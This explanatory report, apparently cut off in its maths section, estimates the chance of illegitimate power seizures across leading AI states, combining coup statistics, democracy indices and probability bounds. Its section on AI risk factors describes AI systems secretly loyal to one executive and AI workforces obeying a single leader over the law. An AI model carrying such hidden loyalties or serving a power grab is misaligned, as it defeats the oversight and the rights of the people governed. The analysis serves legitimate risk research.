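# Correlated Regime Risk Across the Few States Leading AI Development

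## What is being estimated, and for which states?

A few states lead the development of artificial intelligence. Each carries some risk that one person or a small group will seize power there, or entrench the power they already hold, by defeating the rules that limit it. Correlated regime risk is the tendency of those risks to move together. The chance that at least one of these states has such an event over, say, the next ten years depends on this correlation as well as on each state's own risk.

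Hardly anyone has published on that exact question. Political scientists study coups and democratic decline, mostly one country at a time. Statisticians have long studied events that depend on each other, and since 2025 a small literature has examined how AI could help someone take over a state. An answer has to draw on all of this work, but first it needs a definition of the event and a list of states. Two people who agree about the world can reach totals that differ several-fold because they define the event differently for China.

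### The event

An illegitimate concentration of power occurs when a person or small group gains or entrenches control of a state by breaking the rules that limit power, or by keeping those rules on paper while removing their effect. For example, a president might fill a constitutional court with loyalists, so that it still sits but never rules against him. There are three main routes to such a concentration of power.

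In a military coup, officers use their command over troops to replace the government. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explains how coups succeed in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters win by convincing the rest of the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the radio station and a few key buildings and announce that the generals support them. Each unit that hears no objection concludes that the others have accepted the new government, so a minority of the army can be enough.

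In a self-coup, a leader who reached office lawfully abruptly shuts down the bodies that constrain him, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he dissolved Congress with the army's backing. Gradual executive takeover reaches a similar end over years through small steps, many of them legal. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a working democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He groups self-coups and gradual takeovers together as executive coups. For estimating risk, it is better to separate them because only self-coups have a clear date. Counting events per year requires deciding when Venezuela's last effective check failed, and reasonable people will pick different years.

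Failed attempts do not count. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, the National Assembly voted it down within hours. That episode is evidence about the risk in South Korea, but it left no one in power illegitimately. A successful takeover counts no matter who carries it out. Davidson also discusses a "corporate coup", in which the leaders of an AI company use its systems to take over the state. He concedes that history offers little precedent for this, but it would count like any other coup.

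### What would count in a one-party state

In a democracy, elections, courts and a legislature that can block the government all limit power. China has one ruling party and no competitive national elections, so power there is already concentrated. One-party rule still differs from one-person rule, because the Communist Party's Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, and the leader cannot govern without the cooperation of senior officials and commanders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, makes the general point that even dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them.

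Personal rule has replaced party rule when no body inside the party or the army can any longer remove the leader, refuse him or choose his successor against his wishes. This change would count as the event being estimated, as would a coup by a general or a faction against the party leadership, but a move to competitive elections would not. "Illegitimate" here means contrary to the state's own limits on power, and does not imply that party rule had a popular mandate.

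The test can be hard to apply. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as general secretary. One observer will conclude that a limit on personal power has lost its force. Another will point out that the legislature followed the procedure for amending the constitution, and that the more powerful post of general secretary never had a formal term limit. An observer who concludes that personal rule has already arrived must place the event in the past and can estimate only further entrenchment.

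How much China adds to the total therefore depends heavily on the definition. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume a 5% chance over ten years in the United States. The last column gives a range because the total must lie between the larger of the two chances and their sum.

| What counts as the event | Illustrative chance in China | Chance in at least one of the two |
|---|---|---|
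| Only the breakdown of a democracy | 0% | 5% |
| Control by a person or faction that party bodies can no longer remove | 4% | 5% to 9% |
| Any marked tightening of the leader's hold | 40% | 40% to 45% |

The democracy-only definition is too narrow, since a person who escaped every constraint inside the Chinese party-state would hold as much unchecked power as one who did so in Washington. The loosest definition is too broad, because China's figure dominates the total, which then mainly reflects ordinary politics in Beijing. The middle definition is the most useful, though it requires judging the real strength of party bodies, which outsiders can barely observe.

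### Why AI may raise the risk

Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly, and this dependence spreads power. Davidson and his co-authors Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence, and they name three risk factors.

One factor is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. If AI systems replace soldiers and civil servants and put one person's orders above the law, no people are left who could block those orders by refusing to carry them out. A second factor is secret loyalty, where systems appear to serve an institution but actually serve someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built them. The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might control systems far better at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or cyber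 operations than anything their opponents can use. The factors reinforce each other, since someone with exclusive access to the best systems is also well placed to have systems made loyal to them.

Davidson expects the effect to appear first in executive takeovers. Mature democracies have been robust against military coups because soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. These democracies have looked less robust against leaders who dismantle checks from within. In a one-party state, the loyal workforce may be the most important factor, because it would free the leader from the coalition that the test above depends on. Forethought states that the argument applies to autocracies as well as democracies.

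No seizure of power has yet tested this argument. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and the two factors that involve loyalty also require governments or armies to deploy such systems widely. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that takes the danger seriously, lists ways the danger might not materialise. For example, competition could give many groups equally capable systems, or the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could stall. The three factors are good reasons to think that past coup rates understate future risk, but they do not establish by how much.

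### Which states lead

A leading AI state is one whose companies or government develop AI at or near the frontier. The United States and China qualify on every measure, with the United States well ahead on most.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. By contrast, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A lag of some months and a lead of a few per cent can both be true, but the Index also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which Epoch's measure does not show.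 Neither account puts a third country in contention, which is what matters for the list.

Computing power is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) counted three Chinese sites among the 60 largest data centers, some of them still under construction. The Chinese figures are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on China's large computing clusters as a lower bound, and Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total capacity at the end of 2025. Even if China's true share were double the estimate, the United States would have more than three times as much capacity as China.

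Other states are far behind these two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable models released in 2025, a hand-picked set that includes technical advances and widely cited work as well as the most capable systems. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. Hong Kong is part of China, so the longer list has six states: the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

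The United Kingdom's standing depends on how AI development is attributed to countries. Epoch's model data assign Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, which gives the United Kingdom a share in some of the strongest systems in the world. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI computing capacity. The same study warns that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these machines remotely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnam's firms hold one,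 while its territory hosts four. They stress that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, but Taiwan falls outside the definition because it does not develop frontier models.

Adding states to the list can raise the total but never lower it. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that each of the four additional states has a 1% chance over the decade. Together they add at most four percentage points. That is a large change if the two-state total is 5% and a small one if it is 40%, so the choice of list matters most to people who think the risk in the United States and China is low. It makes sense to calculate the total for both lists, and to fix each list at the start of the period. Otherwise a state that catches up in year six would be added then, and the estimate would mix the risk of a seizure of power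 with a forecast of which states will lead in AI.

### Why "at least one" matters, and what it hides

Asking about a seizure of power in any one leading state makes sense only if a single seizure could matter far beyond that state's borders. Forethought argues that it could, because very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others. Whoever had seized power there could then effectively control the rest of the world, perhaps indefinitely.

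*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how accelerating growth could widen one economy's lead over another. If two economies follow the same growth path a year apart, and growth is a steady 3% a year, the leader stays 3% larger. If growth accelerates until output doubles every year, the leader becomes twice as large as the follower, though it is still only one year ahead. The leader could then make its temporary advantage permanent, for instance by securing critical minerals or sites for power generation before anyone else saw their value.

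Several steps in this chain are weak. Growth has to accelerate to rates no economy has ever sustained, and rivals have to fail to catch up, copy or interfere in the meantime. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government, so a group that captured one state may still be far from controlling the world. China is only months behind on models, so anyone who seized power in Washington would still face a capable rival. The case for global reach is therefore strongest for the United States, weaker for China while it trails in computing power, and very weak for Canada or France, where a seizure of power would be a catastrophe mainly for the people who live there.

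The aggregate probability, meaning the chance that the event occurs in at least one leading state, ignores all of this. It counts a seizure in Ottawa the same as one in Washington. It also counts a seizure that lasts a month the same as one that lasts much longer. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers, facing wide public discontent, handed power back. The aggregate probability also ignores how many states are affected. Suppose it is 10% in two imagined worlds, but seizures strike a single state at a time in the first and strike the United States and China together in the second. The second world is much worse, because no leading state would remain outside such control to resist or to offer refuge. An estimate of the chance of a seizure in at least one state should therefore come with an estimate of the chance of seizures in both the United States and China.

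The window is the period the estimate covers, for example 2027 to 2036. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. The hazard can change within the window, for instance as armies automate.

The simplest way to combine the risks in several states is to assume they are independent, so that learning the event had happened in one state would not change our estimate of its chance in another. This assumption can fail in three ways. A common shock, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, changes the risk in several states at once. Contagion occurs when a seizure of power in one state makes a similar seizure in another more likely, for example because would-be imitators learn that it can work. Strategic interdependence arises when governments set policy in response to what their rivals do or may do, as when one state hands control of its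 military AI to a single commander for fear that a rival will do so first.

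## What do existing risk figures for single countries measure?

Calculating a total risk for several states requires a probability for each one. Existing estimates of the annual risk for the United States range from less than one in a million to one in a hundred. Much of that spread arises because the estimates are for different events, places and periods, and rest on different assumptions. Hardly any are for the event defined above.

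### Estimates from the history of democracies

The political scientist Daniel Treisman made the most systematic attempt to estimate the risk for a single country in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021). He fitted survival models to the record of the world's democracies, which in two of his datasets begins in the early 1800s. He used the models to estimate how the hazard of democratic breakdown varies with a country's features, which included income, economic growth, years of democratic experience, earlier breakdowns and the regimes of neighbouring states. Rich, growing and long-established democracies rarely failed. He then entered the latest American values to estimate the hazard for the United States.

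He did this for four datasets, each with its own definition of democracy. The last column below converts his annual figures to ten-year figures, assuming a constant hazard.

| Dataset | What counts as breakdown in the United States | Hazard per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Loses its rating as a "free" country | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| V-Dem | Ceases to be a democracy of any kind | 0.07% | 0.7% |
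| Polity | Falls below 6 on a scale from −10 to +10 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Lexical Index | Ceases to be an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0002% |

The highest figure is 30,000 times the lowest, although the country and the method are the same. A country can lose Freedom House's "free" rating through damage to civil liberties while its elections continue, which helps explain why the figure for losing that rating is so much higher. None of the four definitions depends on whether one person or group has escaped the limits on power.

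Treisman warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously, and notes that such forecasts hold only if past patterns persist. His models rank countries well. When he fitted them to earlier data, the 20 "free" countries they rated most at risk included all five that then lost that rating. But ranking countries is easier than measuring a very small risk. At 0.04% a year, one failure would be expected in about 2,500 country-years of equally safe democracy, and no such record exists. In his Polity estimates, the safest democracy ever to fail was Greece in 1949, with a hazard about five times the American one. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), still concludes that an American breakdown is extremely unlikely.

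Adam Przeworski, a political scientist at New York University, arrived at a much smaller number with a similar method. His work relates the survival of elections to income and to past alternations, in which the governing party lost and handed over power peacefully. In September 2020 he told the Washington Post that the chance of either side in the United States refusing to respect an election result was 1 in 1.8 million elections. The interview is reprinted in Concilium Civitas' *Profesor Adam Przeworski w "Washington Post" o prezydencie Trumpie* (2020). In an online diary, Przeworski (2025) gave the same number for the chance that American democracy would die in a given year. The two statements describe different events and use different units. With a presidential election every four years, the first implies an annual rate a quarter of the second. He has also given 1 in 1.6 million elections,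 in *The American Exceptionalism*, and about 1 in a billion for a constitutional breakdown in 2020, in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History* (2021).

That last article shows where such tiny numbers come from. Przeworski divided history since 1820 into spells, periods in which a country's elections followed the rules without interruption. Of 423 spells, 214 broke down before any alternation. Only 18 got past six alternations, and none of those broke down. The United States has had more than twenty alternations. Eighteen spells without a breakdown suggest that the risk is low, but they are too few to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million. The extra confidence comes from the curve that the model fits to the data.

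Weeks after the interview, Donald Trump lost the November 2020 election and refused to accept the result, which on a literal reading of the interview was the 1-in-1.8-million event. Democracy had not fallen, but Przeworski treated the refusal as an anomaly because he could find nothing comparable in a rich democracy with a long record of peaceful transfers of power between parties. He suggested that the model might omit a factor, such as extreme polarization, that had not been decisive under past conditions. He also pointed out that the model was estimated from breakdowns with exact dates, such as the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973, while elected leaders now often dismantle democracy gradually. By February 2025, he wrote that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening.

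### How much confidence the record can support

Before the 2020 election, a statistics blog published a reply to Przeworski, Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*. It objects that data from about a hundred democracies cannot support a probability as small as 1 in 1.8 million. The best estimate from so little data has a wide margin of error, almost all of it on the side of higher risk.

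The re-estimate starts from democracies at least 50 years old, which together provide 1,076 country-years in which none became a dictatorship. Under the rule of succession, a standard formula, an event that has not occurred in n independent trials has an estimated 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next one. Treating each country-year as a trial gives an estimated risk of about 0.1% a year.

The formula requires independent trials, but country-years are not independent. One president usually governs for at least four of them, and a recession or regional upheaval can affect many countries in the same year. The opposite extreme is to treat each of the 25 older democracies in the data as a single trial, which gives 1/27, or 3.7%. Skeptonomics rejects both extremes and estimates 0.2% to 1% a year, or 2% to 10% over a decade. The annual range is equivalent to roughly 500 to 100 independent trials.

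The post describes its choice of range as a judgement. The range may be too high for the United States, because it pools all old democracies and doesn't account for exceptional wealth. It may also be too low, because it is a starting point that leaves out what is known about a particular year. According to the post, it is easy to reach 5% or 10% for 2020 alone, because the president would not commit to accepting defeat. The range is still more defensible than one in 1.8 million. The clustering that widens it is the same dependence between countries that makes the aggregate probability hard to calculate, so correlation already matters when estimating the risk in a single state.

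### The American decline and the 2026 midterms

The most alarming figures for the United States measure its current level of democracy. They come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores democracy around the world using ratings from thousands of country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with the strength of courts, legislatures and civil liberties. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. It fell 24% in 2025 alone, the largest one-year drop in American data going back to 1789. The United States also lost V-Dem's classification as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years.

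The score for Congress's power to constrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) explains that the electoral components held steady and that V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral democracy. The electoral scores were stable partly because V-Dem reassesses its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 scores for clean elections describe the 2024 vote.

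Treisman had also modelled the loss of liberal-democracy status and found the American hazard extremely low on every measure he used. V-Dem recorded that loss within five years. Polity went further. Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?* reports that its coders stopped counting the United States as a democracy in 2020 and did so again in early 2025. Treisman objected that the 2020 decision broke with Polity's own earlier practice. Either the coders were right and the models were badly overconfident, or the coders were wrong and the models predict something that depends on coders' judgement. Treisman's claim was about breakdown, though. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Stanford FSI's summary of one of his talks, reports that he called an erosion in the quality of American democracy "still quite plausible".

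A V-Dem score of 0.57 rates a country's democracy, and a 24% fall in that score measures erosion, not the probability of breakdown. The index averages over many things, including media freedom and religious liberty, and it can fall a long way while voters and courts can still remove the leader. By V-Dem's coding, Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic all dropped out of the liberal-democracy category in 2019 or 2020, and nobody seized power in any of them. Conversely, someone who had secretly secured the loyalty of a country's military AI could hold decisive power before any expert lowered the country's score.

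An index decline is still evidence about the risk. A president whom Congress does not investigate faces fewer obstacles, and Nord and colleagues found that the United States declined as much in about two years as Hungary did in over four under Viktor Orbán. They also count the United Kingdom, which is on the longer list of leading AI states, among the countries that recently began to autocratize. A forecaster might reasonably raise the probabilities for both countries, but the index does not determine by how much.

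The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are evidence in the other direction. Democrats won both houses of Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win Control of House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026). Kenworthy's *The 2026 US Midterms* (2026) puts turnout at about 49%, the highest in a midterm since the 1940s. Trump, whose response to his own defeat in 2020 was very different, said that Democrats "did a good job" and blamed Republican candidates for the losses, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026).

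The new Congress elected in the midterms can investigate and withhold money, which should repair some of the damage to the component that fell most. But the president still commands the armed forces and the federal agencies, and Democrats alone cannot supply the two-thirds of the Senate needed to remove him. *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* (McFaul, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the result ensures the failure of any further attempt by Trump to undermine democratic institutions over the next two years. Just before the vote, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) rated one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern. *The Midterm Results Are Not a Clean Bill of Health for U.S. Democracy* (Brechenmacher, 2026) more cautiously concludes that electoral accountability works but the hard task of repair remains.

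The midterms show that voters can still take power away from a governing party. That should lower an estimate of the risk of gradual executive takeover during the current presidential term. It is weaker evidence about the early 2030s, or about a seizure of power that does not depend on winning elections.

### South Korea and China

Counts of successful seizures of power leave out failed attempts such as South Korea's martial law. President Yoon declared it on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing its fence, to vote 190 to 0 against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. The Assembly impeached him that month, and prosecutors charged him with leading an insurrection. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, and in June voters elected the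 opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* describes South Korea as having so far fended off major threats.

A dataset of democratic breakdowns does not count South Korea's failed martial law declaration of December 2024. A forecaster can still use the event by splitting the risk into the chance that someone attempts to seize power and the chance that the attempt succeeds. South Korea has had one open attempt since it returned to free presidential elections in 1987. If, for illustration, attempts come once in 40 years and one in ten succeeds, the risk is 0.25% a year, six times Treisman's Polity figure for the United States. The attempt rate is very rough because it rests on one attempt in one country, and the success rate is a guess.

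The case also shows that the success rate depends on how citizens, soldiers and police respond. In its ruling, the Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively. According to Forethought, automated forces could remove the human check that such reluctance provides. If a future president could send loyal machines to surround a parliament, South Korea's success in 2024 would be little guide to the outcome.

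China is harder to assess because the statistical models produce no figure for it. Models of democratic breakdown apply only to democracies, and Treisman remarks that China has never been one. Przeworski's method fails for the same reason. In the 2020 interview reprinted by Concilium Civitas, he lists China among 68 countries that have never had a partisan alternation in power. One-party states would be a suitable comparison group, and the question would be how often their leaders escape the party's control.

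Forecasters have evidence about Xi Jinping's relations with the army. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands China's armed forces on behalf of the party. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the official in charge of military discipline, from the seven men who formed the commission in 2022.

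These purges support opposite conclusions. Zhang Youxia was the country's most senior general and had long seemed close to Xi. If Xi can remove even Zhang, perhaps no commander can refuse him any longer, and personal rule has already replaced party rule. But Xi had approved most of the purged officers himself, and a leader who keeps dismissing his own appointees may have reason to fear them. If so, China still has rival centres of power, and a move against Xi may be more likely than it looks. Outsiders cannot see enough to tell which conclusion is right. The party congress due in 2027 will give them more evidence by showing whether Xi stays on and whether anyone else has a say in the succession.

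The risk figures for China are therefore judgements. Unless the forecaster concludes that China is already under personal rule, the estimate should cover both further consolidation by Xi and a seizure of power by someone else, and the range should be wide.

### Davidson's estimate with AI

None of the historical figures accounts for AI that can replace soldiers and officials. Tom Davidson of Forethought included such AI when he guessed, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, that the risk over the next 30 years was "10% or something". Based on existing political trends without AI, he would put it at around 2%.

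Davidson's 10% estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup is for the United States. In the transcript he says, "I'm thinking about the US here", and gives as reasons that American companies face little regulation and that other institutions constrain the president poorly. The episode's written description and the host's introduction both give the 10% without naming a country, so someone who read only those could take it for the chance of a coup anywhere in the world.

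Every later calculation depends on whether the figure covers the whole world or only the United States. A figure for a coup anywhere in the world already includes the risk from every country, so assigning it to both the United States and China and then combining the two would count the same risk twice. A figure for the United States alone can be used in such a calculation, but only with a separate figure for China. Nothing in the interview justifies using 10% for both countries.

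Davidson does not expect the 10% risk to be spread evenly over the 30 years, at about 3.4% per decade. He thinks the world will move through a dangerous period and that, once governments and armies have handed their work to AI, systems built to maintain a balance of power could make coups rarer than they are today. He also thinks the outcome will probably be settled within about four years of the danger emerging, possibly without an election in between. Most of the 10%, or almost none of it, could therefore fall in a given decade, depending on when sufficiently capable AI arrives. Asked about the next five years, he gave no number but said there was some risk, and only because AI might automate AI research.

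It is also unclear which events the two figures cover. The question was about AI-enabled coups, but the 2% must refer to a takeover without AI. The total is 10% if the 10% figure includes takeovers without AI and closer to 12% if it doesn't, but this difference hardly matters given how rough the estimate is.

Davidson has thought about the mechanism more than almost anyone, but he says he is guessing, and the increase from 2% to 10% isn't based on data. He also gave the figure before the 2026 midterms, which weaken one of his reasons, the lack of constraint on the president, but don't affect the others. His 2% baseline without AI is easier to check. It happens to match Treisman's V-Dem figure, which comes to 2.1% over 30 years, but it is low compared with the range in Skeptonomics, which would give between 6% and 26% over the same period.

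### Calm-period figures and full probabilities

These estimates differ above all in the futures they allow for. A calm-period figure is a probability estimated from ordinary times, which leaves out rare shocks. A full single-country probability averages over everything that might happen in the window, shocks included. With a single possible shock, the relation between them is simple:

full probability = (chance of no shock × risk without it) + (chance of the shock × risk if it comes)

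The calm-period figure is only the "risk without it" in the first term. If the shock is unlikely and does little harm, this figure is close to the full probability. If the shock could make a seizure of power much easier, the full probability can be several times larger, even when the shock is improbable. Przeworski acknowledged this gap years before his famous number, writing in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (LSE EUROPP blog, 2014) that a country might hold a series of peaceful elections and that some outside event might then lead to a coup or a usurpation of power by the incumbent.

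Whether a risk figure assumes calm conditions depends on the shock in question. Treisman's models were fitted to data that include the Great Depression, so they can be used to estimate the effect of a slump. By his Polity estimates, the American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the hazard to Chile's level on the eve of its coup. But his headline figures use recent American growth rates, so they describe the risk in a year without such a slump. No dataset contains a sudden jump in AI capabilities, so the effect of one cannot be estimated in the same way.

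| Estimate | Event, place and window | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman, 0.00002% to 0.6% | Democratic breakdown, United States, one year | Calm-period |
| Przeworski, 1 in 1.8 million | Death of democracy, United States, one year | Calm-period, and too precise for its data |
| Skeptonomics, 0.2% to 1% | Change to dictatorship, a typical old democracy, one year | Averages over past shocks, but calm-period with respect to AI |
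| Nord and colleagues, fall from 0.79 to 0.57 | Decline in democratic quality, United States, 2023 to 2025 | Not a probability |
| Davidson, about 2% | Takeover without AI, United States, 30 years | Calm-period with respect to AI |
| Davidson, about 10% | AI-enabled coup, United States, 30 years | Rough full probability |

Only the last row is an attempt to estimate the probability that the aggregate calculation needs, and it covers one state. For China, South Korea and the other leading states, a forecaster has to estimate the full probability by judgement, starting from a calm-period figure where one exists. Combining Davidson's 10% for the United States with calm-period figures for the other states would make AI appear to threaten only the United States. Adding a separate allowance for an AI shock to his 10% would count AI twice, so a model that treats the shock explicitly should start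 from something like his 2%.

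## How are single-country probabilities combined?

Suppose a forecaster has settled on a full probability for each leading AI state and assumes that the risks are independent. The total then follows from the chance that nothing happens anywhere. If a seizure of power has probability p in one state, that state avoids a seizure with probability 1 − p. Under independence, the chance that every state avoids one is the product of these separate chances, so

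P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose five states have ten-year seizure probabilities of 8%, 5%, 2%, 2% and 2%, all invented for illustration. The chance that none of them has a seizure is 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 82.3%. The aggregate probability, that at least one does, is therefore 17.7%.

The formula can also be written with hazards, which makes it easy to change the length of the window. Divide a window of length T into n short steps. A state with a constant hazard λ has a chance of about λT/n of a seizure in each step, and it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the steps shrink, this approaches exp(−λT). Multiplying across independent states adds the exponents:

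P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) × T)

If the hazard changes during the window, as Davidson expects, the hazard accumulated over the whole window takes the place of λT.

Combining risk across states and years requires adding hazards rather than probabilities. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform for predicting political events, counted 1.65 successful coups a year worldwide from 1960 to 2023. At that rate, the chance of at least one coup in a year is 1 − exp(−1.65), or 81%. The forecaster then halved 81% to get about 40% for six months. Halving the hazard instead gives 1 − exp(−0.825), or 56%. Two independent half-years at 40% each would imply only a 64% chance for the year, which contradicts the original 81%.

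### The dice-roll argument

Edson Reistad reasons in this way in *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, an essay posted under the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty 2026*, which invites writers to publish unpolished drafts. His subject is stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely. He calls the risk "a series of dice rolls for each country" and argues from a risk of 1% per century. That sounds negligible, but the total depends on the number of rolls. If the 1% applies to each country separately, the independence formula gives these totals:

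| Countries | Ten years | A century | A thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 45% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

The table would not apply if the 1% were a worldwide figure, which already covers every country.

The arithmetic is sound, and the probability of "at least one" is the right one to calculate for a regime that never ends, because a single success would be permanent. But the large totals come from long periods or long lists of countries. A constant hazard over a thousand years is not a serious forecast for a technology changing this quickly, and a list of 200 countries includes many whose capture would not threaten anyone else. For the United States and China over one decade, the combined probability is 0.2%.

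The argument therefore implies an alarming risk over a decade only if AI raises each state's risk. Reistad believes it does. In a later comment, he wrote that the technologies needed for stable totalitarianism, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, require weaker AI than those needed for human extinction through misaligned AI. If he is right, 1% per century could be far too low for the coming decades. But the same technologies would reach several states at about the same time, so the states' risks would no longer be independent, which is a reason to doubt the formula that combines them.

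Each country's probability covers a sequence of events. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps". If a state has an 8% chance of a seizure of power, and one seizure in ten leads to permanent rule, its chance of stable totalitarianism is 0.8%. A forecaster who combines figures from different people has to check that they all refer to the same stage, because combining one state's chance of a seizure with another's chance of permanent rule does not produce a meaningful total.

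### Limits that hold under any dependence

A forecaster can set limits on the aggregate probability without knowing how the risks are related. It is at least the largest single-country probability, because every future in which that state has a seizure counts toward it. It is at most the sum of the single-country probabilities, because the sum counts each future once for every state affected, while the aggregate counts it only once. For the five illustrative states, the limits are 8% and 19%.

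The total can equal either limit. It is 8% if the other four states have seizures only in futures where the riskiest state has one too, and 19% if no two states ever have a seizure in the same future. When the probabilities add up to more than 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

The sum has another meaning, which helps to explain what dependence does. It is the expected number of states with a seizure. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, used this reading in a discussion of coup forecasts: ten countries with a 10% risk each should produce one attempt on average. That average is the same whether the attempts are independent or all come at once. What changes is how they are spread across possible futures:

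P(at least one) = expected number of states affected ÷ average number affected when at least one is

In the five-state example, the expected number of seizures is 0.19 regardless of how the countries' risks are correlated. If the risks are independent, futures with at least one seizure have 1.07 on average, so the probability of at least one is 0.19 ÷ 1.07, or 17.7%. At the lower limit of that probability, the average rises to 2.4. Positive dependence tends to lower the probability of at least one seizure by concentrating the same expected number in fewer, worse futures.

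This also explains why the independence figure is so close to the upper limit when probabilities are small. Independent rare events seldom coincide, so adding their probabilities involves little double counting. For two states the double counting is p₁ × p₂, which is only 0.4 percentage points for states at 8% and 5%. For any number of independent states, the sum exceeds the total by at most half the square of the sum. In the five-state example, the sum is 1.3 points above the independence figure, while the lower limit is 9.7 points below it. If the single-country figures are right, wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the total slightly too low or much too high.

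The gap between the independence figure and the limits widens as the sum of the single-country probabilities grows. With ten countries at 10% each, independence gives a combined probability of 65%, but the limits are 10% and 100%. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) covers the general case of n events with a probability of 1/n each. If exactly one of them always happens, the combined probability is 100%, whereas independence gives 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which falls towards 63% as n grows. The ratio between the two approaches e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. According to a theorem described by Ramachandra (2026) in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, no form of dependence can raise the combined probability above that multiple of the independence figure. For the five illustrative states, the ratio is at most 1.07.

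The limits can also be used in reverse, to work out what a published total implies. The Conversation's *No coups occurred in 2018* (2018) reported forecasts from CoupCast, a model that predicts coup attempts from data on elections, economics and conflict. For 2019, CoupCast gave an 81% chance of at least one attempt somewhere in the world and a 55.5% chance of at least one in Africa. The chance of an attempt outside Africa must then have been between 25.5% and 81%, or 57% if the two regions were independent. The assumption about dependence matters a great deal when totals are this high, but for a few states with small risks the independence figure is already close to the maximum.

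### Two states and a conditional probability

For two states, the whole effect of dependence comes down to one number. Let A be a seizure of power in the first state and B a seizure in the second. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the futures with both seizures twice, so their probability has to be subtracted once. That probability is P(A) multiplied by the chance of B in the futures where A happens:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B given A)

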